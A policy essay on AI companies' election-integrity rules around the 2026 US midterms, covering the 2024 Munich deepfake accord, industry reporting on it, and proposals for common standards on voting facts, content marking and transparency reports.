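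Ahmed and Doyle's finding on image generators fits this pattern, as does a warning from senior Democrats in Congress two weeks before the midterms. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Democrats wanted social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content. In their letter, Verified Voting and its allies also complained that several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous year and a half.

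None of this proves that competition was the cause, and some evidence suggests it wasn't. OpenAI has kept its ban on bulk campaign messages even though Anthropic and Google allow them, and it has refused political ads that would have brought in money. A looser rule also isn't always worse. Anthropic narrowed its old ban after users complained, which is how competition should work.

Competition among AI companies can correct excessive limits on honest advocacy fairly well, because a customer whose chatbot refuses to help with an honest leaflet notices and can switch to another. It works poorly for wrong voting information, because a customer who is given the wrong registration deadline may not find out until it is too late, so she has no reason to switch. It works even less well for forgery, because a customer who asks for a candidate's forged confession gets what she wanted, and the harm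 falls on other people.

### Political ads on social media since 2019

Internet companies have already had different rules on political speech. In autumn 2019 Twitter announced it would stop accepting political ads, while Facebook kept accepting them and declined to fact-check what politicians claimed in them. Google also kept accepting them, but limited targeting to age, gender, postcode and the subject of the page where the ad appeared.

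| Company | Rule announced in late 2019 | After US election day in 2020 | Later rule in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, now X | No political ads | Ban continued | Accepts them again since 2023 |
| Facebook | Accepted, without fact-checks of politicians | Paused | Accepted, with disclosure of some AI use |
| Google | Accepted, with limited targeting | Paused | Accepted, with disclosure of some AI use |

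Twitter's ban had little effect on campaigns as a whole. The company said it had earned less than $3 million from political ads in the 2018 midterms, and campaigns could spend that money on Facebook instead. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the company began accepting political ads again the next year, after its advertising revenue had fallen sharply. This supports the worry about lax rules, although a new owner with different views about speech might have lifted the ban anyway.

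The 2020 pauses in political advertising show the danger of companies making the same mistake. Google and Facebook both stopped running political ads after the polls closed, to limit false claims about the result. Both pauses were still in force on 7 December, the deadline to register for the two Georgia runoff elections that decided control of the US Senate. Campaigns therefore couldn't buy registration reminders from either of the two largest sellers of online ads. If one company had kept selling political ads, campaigns could have bought reminders there.

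Just Security also criticised ad pauses because companies set the dates in advance, and the pauses have missed critical points in an election that fell outside those dates. Companies that adopt a common pause would need to agree on how to lift it when the election calendar changes.

### What the Munich accord promised

The best test of voluntary convergence among AI companies is an agreement announced at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and officials, on 16 February 2024. According to O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, the companies agreed to adopt "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections. The text, Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), has eight commitments. In short, the companies promised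 to:

1. develop technology, such as marks and detectors, to reduce the risk from deceptive AI election content
2. assess their models for that risk
3. try to detect such content on their platforms
4. try to respond to it appropriately, with attention to satire and political expression
5. share good practices, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals
6. tell the public how they deal with it
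7. keep consulting civil-society groups and academics
8. support public education about it

The accord's definition of deceptive content covers convincing AI-made images, audio and video that misrepresent candidates or officials or give voters false information about how to vote. It leaves out text, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline or a network of accounts that posts fabricated articles. The accord also excludes models meant mainly for sale to other businesses, although much political software runs on such models. It covers publicly released open-weight models, but provides no way to control copies that people have already downloaded.

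The accord doesn't limit honest campaigning, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed it, could keep or change their different rules on bulk messages without breaking it. Even on deepfakes, where the companies agreed on a common aim, they only had to act "in line with their own policies and practices".

The Munich Security Conference lists 27 companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, ElevenLabs, Stability AI, TikTok and X, but not Midjourney, Mistral, Perplexity or xAI. In August 2024, fake pictures of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump made with xAI's Grok spread widely on X. xAI hadn't signed, though X had. X's promise was hard to break because it committed the company only to seek to detect deceptive content and to seek to deal with it appropriately.

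### How the companies kept their promises

The Brennan Center objected early on that the commitments were "entirely unenforceable" and that the accord included no way to measure progress. A year after the signing, the center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the companies had reported about themselves. The companies had had three opportunities to report: Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories in May 2024, the accord's website collected updates for September, and the Brennan Center sent its own questions in December.

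About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half submitted an update for the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, the responses addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

Some companies gave Warner detailed answers. Google, for example, described its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but gave no specific mechanism. Stability AI named an industry group it had joined but didn't describe anything it had done there.

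The assessment probably rates the companies too favorably, because the Brennan Center accepted their claims without checking them. It had little choice, since the accord set no common measures of progress and gave outside groups no right to audit the companies. The assessment also can't show what the accord achieved, because a company that reported adding watermarks in 2024 might have added them anyway. But it does show that many companies neglected even the easiest promise to keep, which was to tell the public what they were doing.

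The steps in the accord ran only "through 2024", and in June 2026 the civil-society groups were still asking companies to renew it. In a March 2026 letter, reprinted in his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), Senator Warner described the accord and the C2PA coalition as "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before the midterms. He also called them imperfect and no substitute for federal law. Eight of the 17 companies that received the letter, including xAI, Midjourney and Reddit, had never signed the accord.

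Some of the work continued without a renewed accord. More companies now mark AI-made files, partly because of Californian and European law, and OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged information about misuse. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it shares research on election integrity with industry, governments and civil society. It also reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it helped found, planned to share information about risks with non-members.

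Regular, comparable reporting did not become normal practice. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (2024), published five months after the signing, asked developers for regular transparency reports and for researchers' access to data on how people use their products. Just Security asked for much the same in 2025, urging companies to follow the Santa Clara Principles, a social media standard that calls for figures on enforcement and on the accuracy of automated decisions. The civil-society letter of June 2026 repeated the request.

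The accord is therefore good evidence that companies can agree on broad aims and that voluntary reporting tends to be patchy. But it never required a company to change an existing rule, so it is weak evidence about stricter common rules.

### Advice for a stronger agreement

The Brennan Center proposed that future accords specify what companies must report and let outsiders verify it. Companies would pay into a common fund for independent audits, and a board of experts from universities and civil society would supervise the auditors. The fund matters because a company that hires its own auditor can replace one who is too critical. The Brennan Center also wanted outside groups to help write the accords, and it urged legislators to require transparency.

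*The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, September 2026) reported that users could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular AI models. It recommended steps for companies, lawmakers and civil society to take before November. Lawrence Norden is a vice president of the Brennan Center, and including lawmakers and outside groups is consistent with the Center's view that voluntary promises can't replace regulation and oversight. The recommendations came less than seven weeks before the vote, so companies had time to adjust a filter, but legislators had hardly enough time to pass a law.

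### How much harm reviewers found in 2026

The case for common rules also depends on how much damage the existing ones allow. The reviews published so far do not describe a disaster. Open Measures, a company that builds tools for tracking harmful content online, followed social media in the weeks around the midterms. Its *After the Vote* reports many rumours of election fraud, none of which led to disruptive action offline. On election day, thousands of accounts spread reports of power cuts and faulty voting machines and suggested that they were deliberate. The rumours faded considerably after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results.

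This suggests that political leaders had more influence on the rumours than any AI company's rules did. A power cut at a polling station can also start a rumour without a deepfake. But the review is mainly about social media and public order, so it wouldn't have detected cases where a voter missed a deadline because of a chatbot.

Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Pew published the survey on 23 October, and use probably peaked later, in the last days of the campaign. They also cite research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that people asked chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for.

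Even 8% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States is about 22 million people. If a quarter of them asked one question about voting procedures, and between 5% and 8% of the answers were inaccurate, chatbots would have given between 270,000 and 430,000 inaccurate answers. Many of these would have made no difference, because the voter had already registered or checked elsewhere. This kind of harm is hard to see because it produces no viral video, and nobody has counted the people who lost a vote because of a wrong answer.

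The evidence from earlier elections is similar. Before 2024, some commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* quotes that phrase and compares such warnings with the elections of 2023 and 2024. The Brennan Center acknowledged that no direct evidence showed AI-made disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election, but argued that it was already damaging public information. Romania was a more serious case. Just Security noted that the country's Constitutional Court cited extensive use of AI when it annulled the 2024 presidential election after evidence of Russian interference.

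Some harm also falls on people other than voters. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Norden said that misinformation had exposed election officials to growing threats of violence, and that AI-supported conspiracy theories were part of the problem. However, Ahmed found that chatbots themselves consistently pushed back against election conspiracies.

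The evidence from 2026 is too weak to justify all companies imposing emergency limits on honest campaigning. It does justify work on errors in voting information, because auditors have measured these errors directly and companies know how to reduce them.

### Common rules for facts, marks and reports

Companies could adopt common rules for voting information, provenance marking and public reporting, while each still sets its own rules on advocacy. This seems the best arrangement because the common rules would cover harms that customers can't see or that fall on other people.

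| Subject | What companies could agree on | What each could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Voting facts | A minimum accuracy in each language, and one channel for officials' corrections | Whether to use a data feed, a search or a link |
| Marking | A format that all their tools can read | Whether to draw candidates, and in what style |
| Reporting | The same definitions and dates | What else to publish |
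| Advocacy | A ban on deception | Bulk messages, campaign chatbots and help with choosing a candidate |

For voting facts, companies should agree on an accuracy target and let each company choose how to meet it, whether with links alone or with a feed. They could also share a narrow prohibition that would affect few honest campaigns. *The Shortlist*, by the American nonprofit Protect Democracy, recommends that developers forbid the use of their models to interfere with the lawful conduct of elections, including by spreading falsehoods about election laws or processes and by intimidating voters or officials.

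An agreement to follow official information would be hard to apply if officials disagreed. Federal officials brought unsuccessful lawsuits about ballot counting around the 2026 midterms, according to Open Measures. If a federal department and a state gave different answers about whether a late postal ballot would count, a chatbot couldn't follow both. The companies would do best to follow the office that runs the election, mention the dispute, and update the answer when a court rules.

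Common reporting requires companies to define what they count in the same way. Suppose one company bans bulk campaign messages and reports 500 election violations, of which 450 are honest emails. Another permits those emails and reports 50 violations. The first appears to have ten times as much abuse, but both found 50 cases of deception. If both companies counted false voting information and forged statements separately, readers could compare those counts. Audits would still be needed, since a company that looks less carefully will find fewer violations.

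Marking has limits that no agreement can remove. In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a realistic video in which James Talarico seems to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that he never filmed it. A mark can show viewers that the video is synthetic, but they still need journalists and Talarico's own reply to learn whether he ever expressed that view.

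The civil-society groups also urged all developers to restrict the use of their tools for targeted campaigning and political ads, or at least to require labels on AI-made electoral content. A label is a modest requirement for a realistic video, but it would tell readers very little on a leaflet whose grammar a chatbot corrected. The experiments on persuasion give some reason to worry about campaign chatbots, but they don't show that companies should agree to ban them. Different rules also make it possible to find out which limits help.

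Voter targeting is the hardest case for this division, because the voters whose data a campaign uses aren't the AI company's customers and may never learn that their data was used. The reasoning for common rules on forgery also supports common limits here. But campaigns can also sort voters with a spreadsheet or a data broker's software, which no agreement among AI companies would cover, so a privacy law would protect voters better.

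Common rules could also make enforcement mistakes worse. If companies shared a list of banned accounts and each applied it automatically, a campaign that one company had wrongly suspended could lose access to every major chatbot at once. Companies should keep warning each other about influence operations, but to protect equal access, they should share the evidence and let each recipient judge it. They should also promise campaigns a quick appeal in the weeks before a vote.
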